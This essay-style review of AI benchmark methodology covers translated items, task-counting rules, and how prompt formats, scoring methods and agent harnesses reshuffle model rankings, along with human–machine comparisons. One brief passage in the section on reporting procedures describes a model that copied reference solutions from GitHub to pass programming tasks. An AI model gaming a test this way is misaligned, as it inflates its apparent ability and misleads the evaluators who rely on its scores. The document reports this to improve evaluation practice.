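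Translating a test keeps the scoring and sampling the same but can change how hard the questions are. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models two benchmarks in several languages. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that assign an ability to each test-taker and a difficulty to each item. After they corrected for how hard each language was overall, about 48 percent of the math problems they checked, and 32 percent of the questions from a translated version of MMLU, were still noticeably harder or easier than in English. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. A question may depend on an ambiguity or a piece of local knowledge that disappears in translation.

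Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on which ability is of interest. If that ability is math, the translated question tests the same ability with different auxiliary demands, such as reading Swahili, which seems to explain what is wrong with the other criteria. Long division is an auxiliary demand in an algebra exam, where a calculator removes it, but it is what the teacher wants to test in an arithmetic exam. Berriche and colleagues had to decide which abilities were of interest before they standardized their benchmarks. They concluded that none of the eight was meant to test the ability to follow an output format, so they stopped penalizing models for superficial formatting errors.

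Instructions can be auxiliary to what a test measures, too. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* describes a bottlenose dolphin named Talon, who saw two boards with different numbers of dots and was rewarded for choosing the one with fewer. A person could be told the rule, but Talon had to work it out from the rewards. This makes the task harder than comparing the dots alone, unless the experimenters count only the trials after the dolphin has learned the rule.

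The remaining option is to define the task by its practical goal. An engineering firm whose staff always have calculators learns little from an exam that bans them, and a firm whose customers read only a chatbot's words has no use for the probabilities it assigns to answer options. But defining tasks by their goal can make very different activities equivalent. A system that finds the answers online may serve the engineering firm just as well as one that works them out, but a researcher studying mathematical reasoning would not accept one in place of the other.

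In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) propose testing very different artificial systems, such as drone swarms and medical image classifiers, with tasks adapted to each system but meant to target the same abilities. The tests would have more in common than a practical goal, but they would not follow an identical procedure. The proposal is modeled on animal psychology, where researchers have adapted string-pulling puzzles to many species. Meertens, Lee and Deroy acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether such puzzles measure the same ability in different species.

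A full record of a test includes its items, answer key and scoring rules, so an observer can check whether two tests match on them. But criteria based on these features lead to odd judgments about which tests are the same task. We correct those judgments by appealing to auxiliary demands and practical goals, which depend on what someone wants to know.

### Small changes that add up

Counting two tests as the same task whenever they are similar enough might let us avoid choosing K, but it can't sort tests into separate groups. That requires an equivalence relation, which must be transitive, and "similar enough" is not: A can be similar enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart. Some tolerance is still unavoidable, because no one can repeat a test exactly.

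*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a similarity rule to count the distinct tasks in a training set. A language model turned each task description into a vector, which we can picture as an arrow. Two descriptions counted as distinct tasks if the cosine distance between their arrows, 1 minus the cosine of the angle, was more than 0.15. Suppose the arrows for three descriptions, A, B and C, point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The distance from A to B is 1 − cos 30° ≈ 0.13, and so is the distance from B to C, so each pair counts as the same task. The distance from A to C is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5, so those two count as different tasks. A program that starts with A and removes duplicates would remove B and keep C, leaving two tasks. If it started with B, it would remove both A and C, leaving one.

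Harnesses can drift in the same way. If a tester keeps accepting 10 percent increases in the time limit, the limit will be more than ten times as long after 25 of them. The tools allowed can also change gradually. An exam board might replace a four-function calculator with a scientific one, then a graphing one, then one that solves equations, then a laptop that runs algebra software, and finally a laptop connected to the internet. Each device is only a little more useful than the one before, but by the end pupils can look up a worked solution instead of having to know how to solve the problem.

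Each way around this has a drawback. Merging every pair linked by a chain restores transitivity, but it makes the first and last exams the same task. Comparing each version with a single official version stops the drift, but two accepted versions can still differ from each other by more than the tolerance. If the official time limit is 100 minutes and the tolerance is 10 percent, versions lasting 90 and 110 minutes both count as the same task, although the second is 22 percent longer than the first. Exact matching on chosen features is always transitive, but it brings back the problem of choosing the features.

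### Theories of tasks

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues hoped to replace these case-by-case judgments with a general theory. They compared AI with aeronautics, where engineers know what it means to change the wind speed or the descent angle and can predict the effect on an airplane. AI researchers had nothing similar for tasks. Researchers have to hold the task constant to attribute a difference in results to the systems, but they will never test all systems on the same tasks. Thórisson and colleagues argued that a theory of how tasks relate would make it possible to compare systems tested on different tasks.

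In their sketch, a world consists of variables, rules for how they change, and a starting state. A problem specifies goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. A task is a problem assigned to an agent, including how the agent learns what to do. Telling an agent a rule and rewarding it for following that rule would therefore be different tasks.

Their example is a car that has to cover 8 units of distance on a frictionless surface with 10 joules of fuel. At full power, the car uses up its fuel in 1 second and coasts the rest of the way, reaching the target 2.863 seconds after it starts. A driver who burns only 0.15 joules a second takes 9.865 seconds and has 8.52 joules left. The slow driver fails because the goal includes a deadline of 5 seconds, but would do better than the fast one if the goal were to save fuel.

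It is less clear that we could use the theory to decide when two tasks are the same. Thórisson and colleagues wanted to measure distances between tasks in physical terms such as time and energy. These measures work better for driving than for exams, since two exam papers can be physically almost identical but contain quite different questions. They also wanted to vary a task without changing its "nature", and said that adding friction, wind or hills would make the driving task more complex without changing the nature of the model. A rally driver might say that such conditions do change the nature of the task. The theory needs a way to determine which changes affect a task's nature, and a list of physical measurements doesn't seem to provide one. They said that a complete theory did not yet exist.

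Barack and Jaegle raise a more basic problem with the rule that two tasks differ if their mathematical descriptions differ and neither reduces to the other. Two theorists may describe the same task differently, so different descriptions don't guarantee different tasks. Two descriptions may also agree in every situation observed so far but differ in a later one, just as doubling and squaring give the same answer for 2 but not for 3. And many different tasks may share one formal description, so we would have to add details of the context to tell them apart.

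They conclude that the intelligence of different agents is "incommensurable", because performance always belongs to an agent in a context. Taken literally, this would make a test on Monday incomparable with a test on Tuesday. They avoid that result with an analogy from curve fitting. In the equation y = mx + b, x can vary along a single line, but changing m or b gives a different line. Likewise, only some features of a context can vary without making it a new context, though they don't say which. They also grant that researchers can compare agents on a fixed set of tasks in a fixed context. This makes their position less radical than it sounds, because comparisons are possible once someone has chosen the equivalent of K.

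Later researchers have mostly made that choice for a particular purpose instead of looking for a universal one. Alam (2026), in *Trace*, built 1,000 visual reasoning tasks for training AI models and needed a rule for counting them. Under Alam's rule, two definitions describe the same task if they share the kind of scene, the program that computes the answer, the type of answer, and the rule for rewarding it. Asking for the largest spread in a chart and asking for the smallest are one task. Counting the objects that are red *and* round is a different task from counting those that are red *or* round, because the computation is different. Changing the colors or the number of objects does not make a new task.

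Alam's rule is clear, and it is an equivalence relation if we read "match" strictly. Its purpose is to avoid giving any task too much weight in training. The training program picks tasks at random with equal probability, so a task split into several would be picked too often. The rule allows the number of objects to vary within a task, but a psychologist might treat counting 4 objects at a glance and counting 40 as separate tasks, since they seem to be different skills for a person.

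### What evidence can show

Evidence can overturn a claim that two tests are equivalent. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a common check called convergent validity, which says that two benchmarks should rank models in similar orders if they measure the same skill. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a related attempt to predict results on 54 benchmarks. For 17 of them, results on other benchmarks gave better predictions than the benchmark's own tasks did. So a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to which tasks belong together.

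If two tests rank models differently, that is stronger evidence that they are different tasks than similar rankings would be that they are the same task. Some models are better than others at almost everything, so a sample that includes both weak and strong models will produce similar rankings on very different tests. Berriche and colleagues analyzed scores for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that a single dimension accounted for 95 percent of the variation. Those tasks range from recalling facts to working out who carried out an attack, and few security experts would call them the same task.

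Error patterns are better evidence than total scores of whether two tests are the same task. If two versions of an exam are equivalent, the same questions should be hard in both, and a pupil who gets question 7 wrong in one should tend to get it wrong in the other. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which discusses tests of bias, notes that we can compare scores from two versions of a test only if both measure the same thing. Psychologists call this requirement *measurement invariance*. The paper recommends checking whether a model's preferences on individual items carry over between languages, and how much the results differ when testers repeat the procedure in the same language. Models vary from run to run, so a difference between versions means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of one version.

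Two tests aren't the same task just because training on one improves scores on the other. When Alam trained two models on 64,000 of the generated puzzles, their average scores on 24 outside benchmarks rose by 3.5 and 4.1 points. The training evidently helped with other kinds of problems, but they are still different tasks, just as running and cycling are different tasks even though each makes people fitter. Transfer also comes in degrees, and no particular degree makes two tasks the same.

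Even the best of these tests needs an assumption that it can't check. In the simplest form of item response theory, the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability θ and an item's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If every model does worse in Swahili, the questions may have become harder (a higher b), or the models may be less able in Swahili (a lower θ). The predicted answers are the same either way, just as Reichenbach's universal force would change every rod alike. To line up the scales, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as fixed points. They could then detect which of the other items had shifted. This choice is sensible, but it is a coordinative definition, and other fixed points might give a different count of shifted items.

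Using people's judgments to decide whether two tasks are the same still requires choosing what to ask them. He and colleagues asked three annotators whether 500 pairs of tasks required materially different skills or uses of tools. A rule that compared the tool calls in a sample solution agreed with the majority 87 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the rule based on cosine distance. That supports the tool-call rule, but annotators asked whether two tasks served the same practical goal might have favored another rule.

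Some of these choices change the number of tasks without changing a study's conclusion. He and colleagues studied what kind of variety helps most in training AI agents. They counted their 10,240 task descriptions under six different rules and got between 6,120 and 10,240 distinct tasks. Under every rule, adding new environments helped more than adding new tasks, and adding new tasks helped more than repeated attempts at the old ones.

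## The same questions under different test procedures

Testers can ask the same questions in different ways. In a multiple-choice exam, they can label the options with letters or digits, list them in any order, and read a model's choice from its written answer or from the probabilities it assigns. Benchmarks usually don't specify these details. The argument about AI depends on the premise that different admissible definitions of a task give different comparisons. The most direct way to test that premise is to keep the questions and models the same and change only the procedure.

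### Twenty-six ways to give one exam

Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 procedures. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters and publicly available weights. The questions came from four well-known benchmarks, including MMLU.

In 24 of the 26 procedures, the model wrote an answer and a program searched it for a letter or a digit. These procedures combined four prompt wordings with six orders of the options. In the other two, Parupudi showed the model only the question and took the option whose text had the highest probability under the model. All 26 procedures appear in published evaluations, and Parupudi designed none of them to cause errors. The models always gave their most probable output, so their answers did not vary randomly.

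Under the reference procedure (options labeled "A.", "B." and so on, in their original order, with written answers), gemma4-31b came first with 88 percent. Across all 26 procedures, the same model scored anywhere from 31 to 89 percent. Even the steadiest models moved by more than 18 points. A typical procedure reversed about 29 percent of the 66 possible pairs of models, compared with the reference ranking. Four different models came first under at least one procedure:

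| Procedure | Number | First place | Lead over second, in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer, options "A." | 6 | gemma4-31b, all 6 | 158 to 206 |
| Written answer, options "(A)" | 6 | gemma4-31b, all 6 | 187 to 240 |
| Written answer, options "1." | 6 | qwen3-14b, all 6 | 91 to 292 |
| Written answer, options "A)", told to read carefully | 6 | gemma4-31b 4, qwen3-14b 2 | 7 to 27 |
| Probability of each option's text | 2 | llama3.3-70b 1, mixtral-8x7b 1 | 1 and 3 |

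Four models each won at least one procedure, but two of them won 24 of the 26. Eighteen of those 24 wins were by at least 91 items, and the other six were by less than 1 percent of the questions. Llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b won the remaining two procedures, by one item and by three, and Parupudi calls the choice between those two a coin flip. When Parupudi dropped one of the four benchmarks, mixtral-8x7b lost its only win. It is still striking that mixtral-8x7b was competing for first place, since it came 11th of 12 under the reference procedure.

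The two probability procedures hide the options from the model, so a tester might reasonably say that they set a different task. Excluding them leaves two possible winners, gemma4-31b and qwen3-14b, and which one wins depends mainly on whether the options are labelled with letters or digits.

The best score fell from about 88 percent with "A." labels to about 62 percent with digits, though digits probably don't make questions about science or history harder. The marking may explain part of the drop. Parupudi cut off each answer after eight tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program marked an answer wrong if it found no standalone digit from 1 to 4. A model that began with an explanation could score nothing even if it would have reached the right answer. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to later work. Until someone does that, qwen3-14b's six wins with digits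 may show only that it handles an unfamiliar answer format better, which is an auxiliary demand if the exam is supposed to test knowledge.

The tally of 16 wins to 8 doesn't show which of the two models is better, because it depends on which procedures Parupudi included. Three of the four wordings used letters. If three had used digits and one had used letters, qwen3-14b might have won most of the contests.

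### Do neighboring models really tie?

Parupudi also makes the bolder claim that the order of neighboring models comes entirely from questions they answer inconsistently. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 procedures or wrong under all 26. For the 11 pairs of neighbors in the reference ranking, Parupudi looked only at the questions that were stable for both models. In five pairs the models agreed on every such question, in four they disagreed on exactly one, and in the other two their disagreements canceled out. On average, the remaining questions accounted for 95.7 percent of the gap between neighbors. Parupudi concludes that a comparison should use the stable questions, and that by this standard the neighbors are tied.

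Very few items pass such a strict test. The pairs had between 72 and 336 stable items out of 3,679. Gemma4-31b was bound to have few. It scored 31 percent under one procedure, so it couldn't be right every time on more than 31 percent of the items, and it scored 89 percent under another, so it couldn't be wrong every time on more than 11 percent.

The items that remain are also the ones on which two models are likely to agree. Suppose model A has a 99 percent chance of answering any item correctly under any procedure, model B has a 95 percent chance, and all these chances are independent. A is then better by 4 points, or about 147 items, under every procedure. The share of items that both get right all 26 times is

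(0.99 × 0.95)²⁶ ≈ 0.20

or about 750 items. An item on which they stably disagree would require A to be right 26 times and B to be wrong 26 times. The chance of that is (0.99 × 0.05)²⁶, which is practically zero. A and B would tie on the stable items even though A is better on any ordinary understanding of the word. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so stable disagreements are more likely than in this example, but the selection works in the same direction.

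Parupudi's results include such a case. Mixtral-8x7b beat llama3.2-3b by 8.2 points under the reference procedure, and llama3.2-3b did not outscore it under any of the 26 procedures, which makes their order as robust as an ordering can be in this experiment. Yet the two models tie on their 230 stable items, so Parupudi's test classifies their order as an artifact of the procedure. Parupudi acknowledges that the stable sets are small and does not claim that the models are equally capable. Adding procedures would not solve this problem, because each new procedure can only remove items from the stable set.

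Counting how often each order holds is more informative. Qwen3-32b lost to its neighbor qwen3-4b under only one procedure. In three of the 11 pairs, the model that ranked lower on the reference leaderboard won under most of the 26 procedures. Many of the orderings therefore depend on the procedure, although the ties on stable items are poor evidence of this.

### Prompt formats and the middle of the table

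Model rankings on questions about images are also stable in some cases and unstable in others. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on five sets of these questions. They created 48 formats with the same meaning by varying the option labels, the punctuation after each label and the mark between options. They also rotated the options so that a preference for one position could not affect the result.

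On one dataset, the model LLaVA-OV went from second-lowest to first when the format changed, and its score moved by nearly 50 points. On two others, it ranked first in every format and only the lower ranks changed.

They traced part of the effect to how a model's software divides text into tokens. In some formats it joins an opening bracket to the letter after it, so the model receives "(A" as one unit instead of a plain "A", although it has to answer with a plain "A". This never happened with Gemma-3, whose scores varied least. Such a format is clearly harder for some models than for others, for reasons unrelated to visual ability.

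When the prompt changed in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, the ranking changed mostly in the middle. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on summarizing 850 EU legal documents under a generic prompt, the benchmark's usual prompt and a more specific one. More specific prompts raised the average score. The median model's score changed by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts, whereas the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Individual models moved by up to seven places, but the strong and weak groups stayed separate. Many models in the middle had almost the same score, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one past several others.

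In *MÖVE*, the choice of prompt would not affect a decision between a model near the top of the leaderboard and one near the bottom, but it might affect a decision between the models in sixth and ninth place. On some other benchmarks, even the top and bottom of the ranking are unstable, as LLaVA-OV's rise from second-lowest to first shows.

### Swapping the harness around an agent

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The harness can affect the result at every step, so we might expect it to have a larger effect than a prompt format does.

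Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The percentages solved were:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

They then divided the variance in outcomes by source, counting each attempt as 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7 percent, differences between models for 2.65 percent, and differences between harnesses for 0.29 percent. Particular pairings of model and harness added 0.36 percent. The remaining 65 percent was variation from run to run.

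These figures are shares of the variation between single attempts, most of which comes from the tasks and from luck, so the model's share can be small even when the choice of model matters. When a fraction p of attempts succeeds, the variance of the outcomes is p(1 − p), which is about 0.057 here. The three models' average scores were 97.1, 96.2 and 88.5 percent. The variance of those averages, written as fractions, is about 0.0015, or 2.6 percent of 0.057. The model's share therefore corresponds to a gap of about 8.5 points between best and worst. The harness's share corresponds to averages from 92.2 to 95.2 percent, a gap of 3 points.

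Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report the opposite pattern. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 programming tasks in three harnesses of their own. The minimal harness had no retries or checks on the model's work, and the full one added both and a way to return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal harness to the full one raised each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points. Switching models within one harness changed the score by at most 5 points. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

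Both results can be correct, because a variance ratio depends on which models and harnesses the researchers include. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and designed their harnesses to differ widely. Dan and colleagues used three existing harnesses and included one clearly weaker model, Inkling. Without Inkling, the two models' averages differ by 0.9 points, about as much as the harness averages do. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks and comparable models, and concede that they have no independent test of whether models are comparable.

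They also count six reversals of order in nine comparisons, but each reversal depends on at least one lead of 2.5 points or less, which can come from chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that earlier researchers ran one unchanged setup ten times on a similar benchmark and got scores that differed by up to 6 points.

Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with that of repeating a run. They ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. On 45 hard programming tasks, repeating a run unchanged altered the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks. Changing the harness also altered 13 percent, and no harness was best for every model. Changing the model altered 26 percent.

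The harness did change the cost for some models. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, a run in the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as one in the cheapest. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success from using Claude Code. With Claude Opus 5.5, the harnesses differed in cost by less than 10 percent. Harnesses with similar success rates can therefore differ greatly in cost for a buyer who pays by the token.

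There were also exceptions on success. With one model, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on a larger set of 445 tasks. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after cutting off a response at its limit, but OpenCode did not. With another model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

Other experiments have found much larger swings. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, once each. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Each of the other nine models scored 5 to 9.5 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Liu and Han cite another experiment in which one model's scores spanned 27.4 points across five harnesses. In that experiment, one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter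 connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. At least some of the largest swings probably come from faulty connections, which testers can find and repair.

Here too, the models at the top and bottom changed rank less than those in the middle. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score in six of Yao and colleagues' seven harnesses, but Kimi-K3 was ninth of ten in Claude Code and tied for third in OpenCode. On the hard tasks in Liu and Han's experiment, one model came first and another came last in all three harnesses. The exception is Yao and colleagues' set of 26 tasks with images or other media, on which five different models led across the seven harnesses. With so few tasks and only one run each, chance may explain some of those changes.

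### When the order changes and when only the level does

A little algebra explains why some changes of procedure reverse a ranking and others leave it alone. Write the score of model m under procedure h as

S(m, h) = μ + a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h)

where μ is the overall average, a(m) is how far the model usually stands above or below it, and b(h) is how much the procedure raises or lowers scores in general. The last term, c(m, h), is whatever is peculiar to that pairing of model and procedure. The difference between models A and B under the same procedure is then

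S(A, h) − S(B, h) = a(A) − a(B) + c(A, h) − c(B, h)

The term b(h), which acts like Reichenbach's universal force, cancels. The models' ranking reverses only when the pairing terms favor the weaker model by more than its usual deficit, either because the deficit is small or because the pairing effect is large.

Rosenthal and colleagues compared models under 48 formats. On one dataset, the larger of two Gemma-3 models beat the smaller under every format, and its worst score (41.8 percent) was higher than the smaller model's best (36.3 percent). The gap between two Qwen2.5-VL models was narrower. The larger one averaged only 3 points more than the smaller one, whose score varied by 9 points across formats, and the smaller model won under 7 of the 48.

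In Parupudi's experiment, the pairing effect was large. With "A." labels in the original order, gemma4-31b led qwen3-14b by 8 points. Replacing the letters with digits, with no change to either model, lowered qwen3-14b's score by about 17 points and gemma4-31b's by at least 27, which put qwen3-14b ahead.

A change of procedure can also lower scores sharply and still leave a strong model ahead. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents requests to change existing software, using the same harness throughout. On average, the agents completed 95 percent of the requests when they received them one at a time, but only 51 percent of the chains in which they had to carry out 20 requests in a row, building on their own earlier code.

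The two percentages measure different things, because one uncorrected mistake spoils a chain. An agent with an independent 95 percent chance of success on each request would complete all 20 without a mistake only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 still did better than Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both on chains and on single requests that built on human-written code. But Fable 5 was 0.3 points ahead of Opus 5 on the single requests and 10 points behind on chains. The ranking on chains also depended on the number of tries, with GPT-6 Astra third by average success per attempt but seventh when one success in eight attempts was enough.

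A test procedure can also remove the differences between models' scores. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no AI model scored 96.8.

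The scoring was also faulty, because invented records earned as much as correct ones. After the researchers let the models make the decisions and checked the records against the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. A researcher who wants to compare the models needs this revised procedure, but a tie may be the right result for a company that will use the original harness, since the harness will make the decisions whichever model the company buys.

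### Reporting the procedure

Some test procedures should be left out of the comparison. Before Dan and colleagues blocked internet access, one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. A test that gives a model access to the answers is a worse measure of how well it programs. Evidence like this can narrow the choice of procedure, as Regnault's experiments narrowed the choice of thermometer.

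Usually, more than one test procedure is reasonable, and the least demanding proposal is that testers say which one they used. Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card". It would describe the computing environment and budgets, the tools, how the harness manages the model's context, its rules for retrying and stopping, what it logs, how it checks answers, and what it permits the model to do. For multiple-choice tests, Parupudi proposes that testers disclose the scoring method before anything else, because it had the largest effect. On average, 60 percent of answers were correct under every order of the options, but only 31 percent were correct under every scoring method.

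Readers can learn from disclosure that two scores came from different procedures, but they still can't work out what the scores would have been under the same one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs for making that comparison. Testers can run every model in the same harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness. Or they can deliberately vary the harness, testing at least two models in each of at least two harnesses, and report how often the ranking reverses. In their main results, Dan and colleagues instead run most Claude and GPT models in their own developers' harnesses. They report scores for systems, meaning a model together with its harness and effort setting, and don't claim to have isolated the model.

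Liu and Han add that testers should repeat a run with nothing changed whenever they compare harnesses. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. In one of their own runs on the larger set, a 3.4-point gap between two harnesses was statistically significant, though the same harnesses had been within 0.2 points of each other in the previous run.

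Parupudi proposes replacing the single score with a band, and "31 to 89" is a less misleading summary of gemma4-31b's results than "88". But bands alone can hide a stable order. Mixtral-8x7b's scores ran from 48 to 66 percent and llama3.2-3b's from 40 to 61, so the bands overlap considerably, although llama3.2-3b never came out ahead. Readers also need to know how many procedures each model won under. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading their rankings as broad tiers, which suits a benchmark whose middle ranks are close together.

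Shortened benchmarks need to be checked separately. To save money, testers often keep only the items that best separate strong models from weak ones, known as the most discriminating items. Parupudi found that results on these items were somewhat more likely than results on others to change with the test procedure. Depending on the procedure, four models could come first on the full set of questions, compared with an average of 5.1 on 100 randomly chosen items and 5.7 on the 100 most discriminating. Most of the added instability came from having fewer items, and the rest came from choosing the most discriminating ones.

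Testers who vary the procedure but want one final ranking still have to choose which procedures to include and how much weight to give each. A different mixture of letters and digits could produce a different winner. A company can avoid this choice by testing the models in the harness it will use, but readers of a public leaderboard use many different harnesses. The leaderboard's organizers have to choose the mixture themselves, or publish the results for each procedure and let readers choose.

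## Comparing people with machines

Testers can run two models in the same harness but can't put a person in one, so they usually give people and models the same questions. For *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave the same 9,600 pairs of sentences and questions to 211 undergraduates and six language models. The students took part for course credit, and the models received each pair as a prompt with no worked examples. Identical wording doesn't settle whether the task was the same. For instance, people get tired, but researchers can repeat an algorithm's trials without worrying about fatigue, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out.

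Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people and machines given the same photograph may be processing different images. Human sight is sharp and colored at the center of gaze, and blurry and almost colorblind toward the edges. A vision program receives an image that may be equally sharp everywhere. The program may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can describe the picture in any words.

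### Performance and competence

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, borrowed the distinction between *competence* and *performance* from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states behind an ability. Performance is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. An English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" makes a performance error, because they still know the past tense of "swim", while one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in the language.

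Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to distinguish a lack of ability from an obstacle to showing it. Babies drop their toys, but they also stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. It seems that they expect unsupported objects to fall but drop toys because they can't control their hands. Accounting for such obstacles can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts may be unsuited to speaking English, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

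Firestone wants comparisons of people with machines to be *species-fair* in this way, and describes several methods. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Programs that classify images were known for changing their answers after alterations too small for people to see. Researchers put a model of the retina in front of such programs and altered a picture of a cat until the programs called it a dog. People who were shown the altered picture for a moment also called it a dog.

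Researchers can also restrict people to the answers available to a machine. Some image-recognition programs confidently labeled meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which no person would do unprompted. But when people had to choose from the programs' own labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison sometimes needs different test materials for people and machines. Researchers used experiments on people to select small patches of photographs for testing object recognition. When the patches shrank slightly, people's accuracy dropped sharply, whereas the accuracy of image programs seemed to decline gradually. The researchers took this for a basic difference between human and machine vision. But when Christina Funke and colleagues selected patches by testing machines, the machines' accuracy also dropped sharply.

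Firestone thought one gap remained after all such allowances. Nine image-recognition networks, trained to judge whether two shapes were the same, stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing after a million. This was evidence about the networks of the time. Other researchers had attributed the failure to the networks' design, in which information flows only forward. That explanation came into doubt when Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that visual reasoning might not need feedback.

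### Trained people and unprepared models

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...", a reader has to match the verb "holds" with its subject "man", and "are" with "keys", although other nouns come in between. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as a hallmark of human language.

Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people on nested sentences in 2021 and language models in 2022. According to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), models such as GPT-2-XL were nearly perfect on short nested clauses but fell below chance when a three-word phrase like "near the cabinet" lengthened the clause. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that models of this type were fundamentally limited.

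Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, examples, substantial training and feedback on their answers, while the models had received none of this. In 2023 Lampinen gave the same task to the model Chinchilla, with several example sentences before each test sentence, and the model did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results and found that, even after training, people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures.

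People who were new to the hard sentences did about as badly as models that had seen no examples. A model that had seen examples did better than people with training. People did better than models only when the people had practiced and the models had seen no examples.

Lampinen's comparison isn't perfectly matched either. Chinchilla is a different model from GPT-2-XL, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement. A larger model alone wasn't enough, though, since the much larger GPT-3 had also failed to beat chance in that condition. Chinchilla's prompt also included the examples with every question, while people had to remember their training, which may have favored the model. All these models are now several generations old, but the case still matters because changing only the model and what came before the question overturned a claim of fundamental limitation.

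Some later researchers have varied the context for both people and models. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025), both played a matching game in which a random guess succeeds about one time in 12, with earlier rounds shown in reverse order, shuffled or left out. In the two conditions that allowed the comparison, people were more similar to each other than to models in which items they got right.

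### How demands distort the gap

Developmental psychologists call the obstacles that keep a child from showing an ability "task demands", and the term "auxiliary demands" comes from this usage. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two methods for each type of problem. On reasoning problems, a model either had to produce the answer or only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others. On language problems, either the model answered a question about a text or the researchers directly measured the probabilities it assigned to the text.

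They measured the effect on accuracy as a difference in log odds. If p is a model's accuracy under the easier procedure and q its accuracy under the more demanding one,

demand gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

Suppose a small model scores 80 percent when it chooses from listed answers and 50 percent when it produces its own. The gap between its scores, in log-odds, is ln 4 − ln 1 ≈ 1.39. A large model that scores 95 and 90 percent has a gap of ln 19 − ln 9 ≈ 0.75. The models are 15 percentage points apart when they choose answers and 40 points apart when they produce them.

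Hu and Frank found that the gap was smaller for larger models in analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not reliably in trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. For analogies and word prediction, the gap also shrank as a single model was trained.

Guessing may explain part of this gap. A model that guesses at random gets some multiple-choice questions right but almost none when it has to write the answer itself, so it shows a gap without any hidden ability. Guessing can't explain the gap in word prediction, which has no options to choose between, or in grammar, where both procedures compare two sentences. The evidence of hidden ability is therefore stronger for language than for reasoning.

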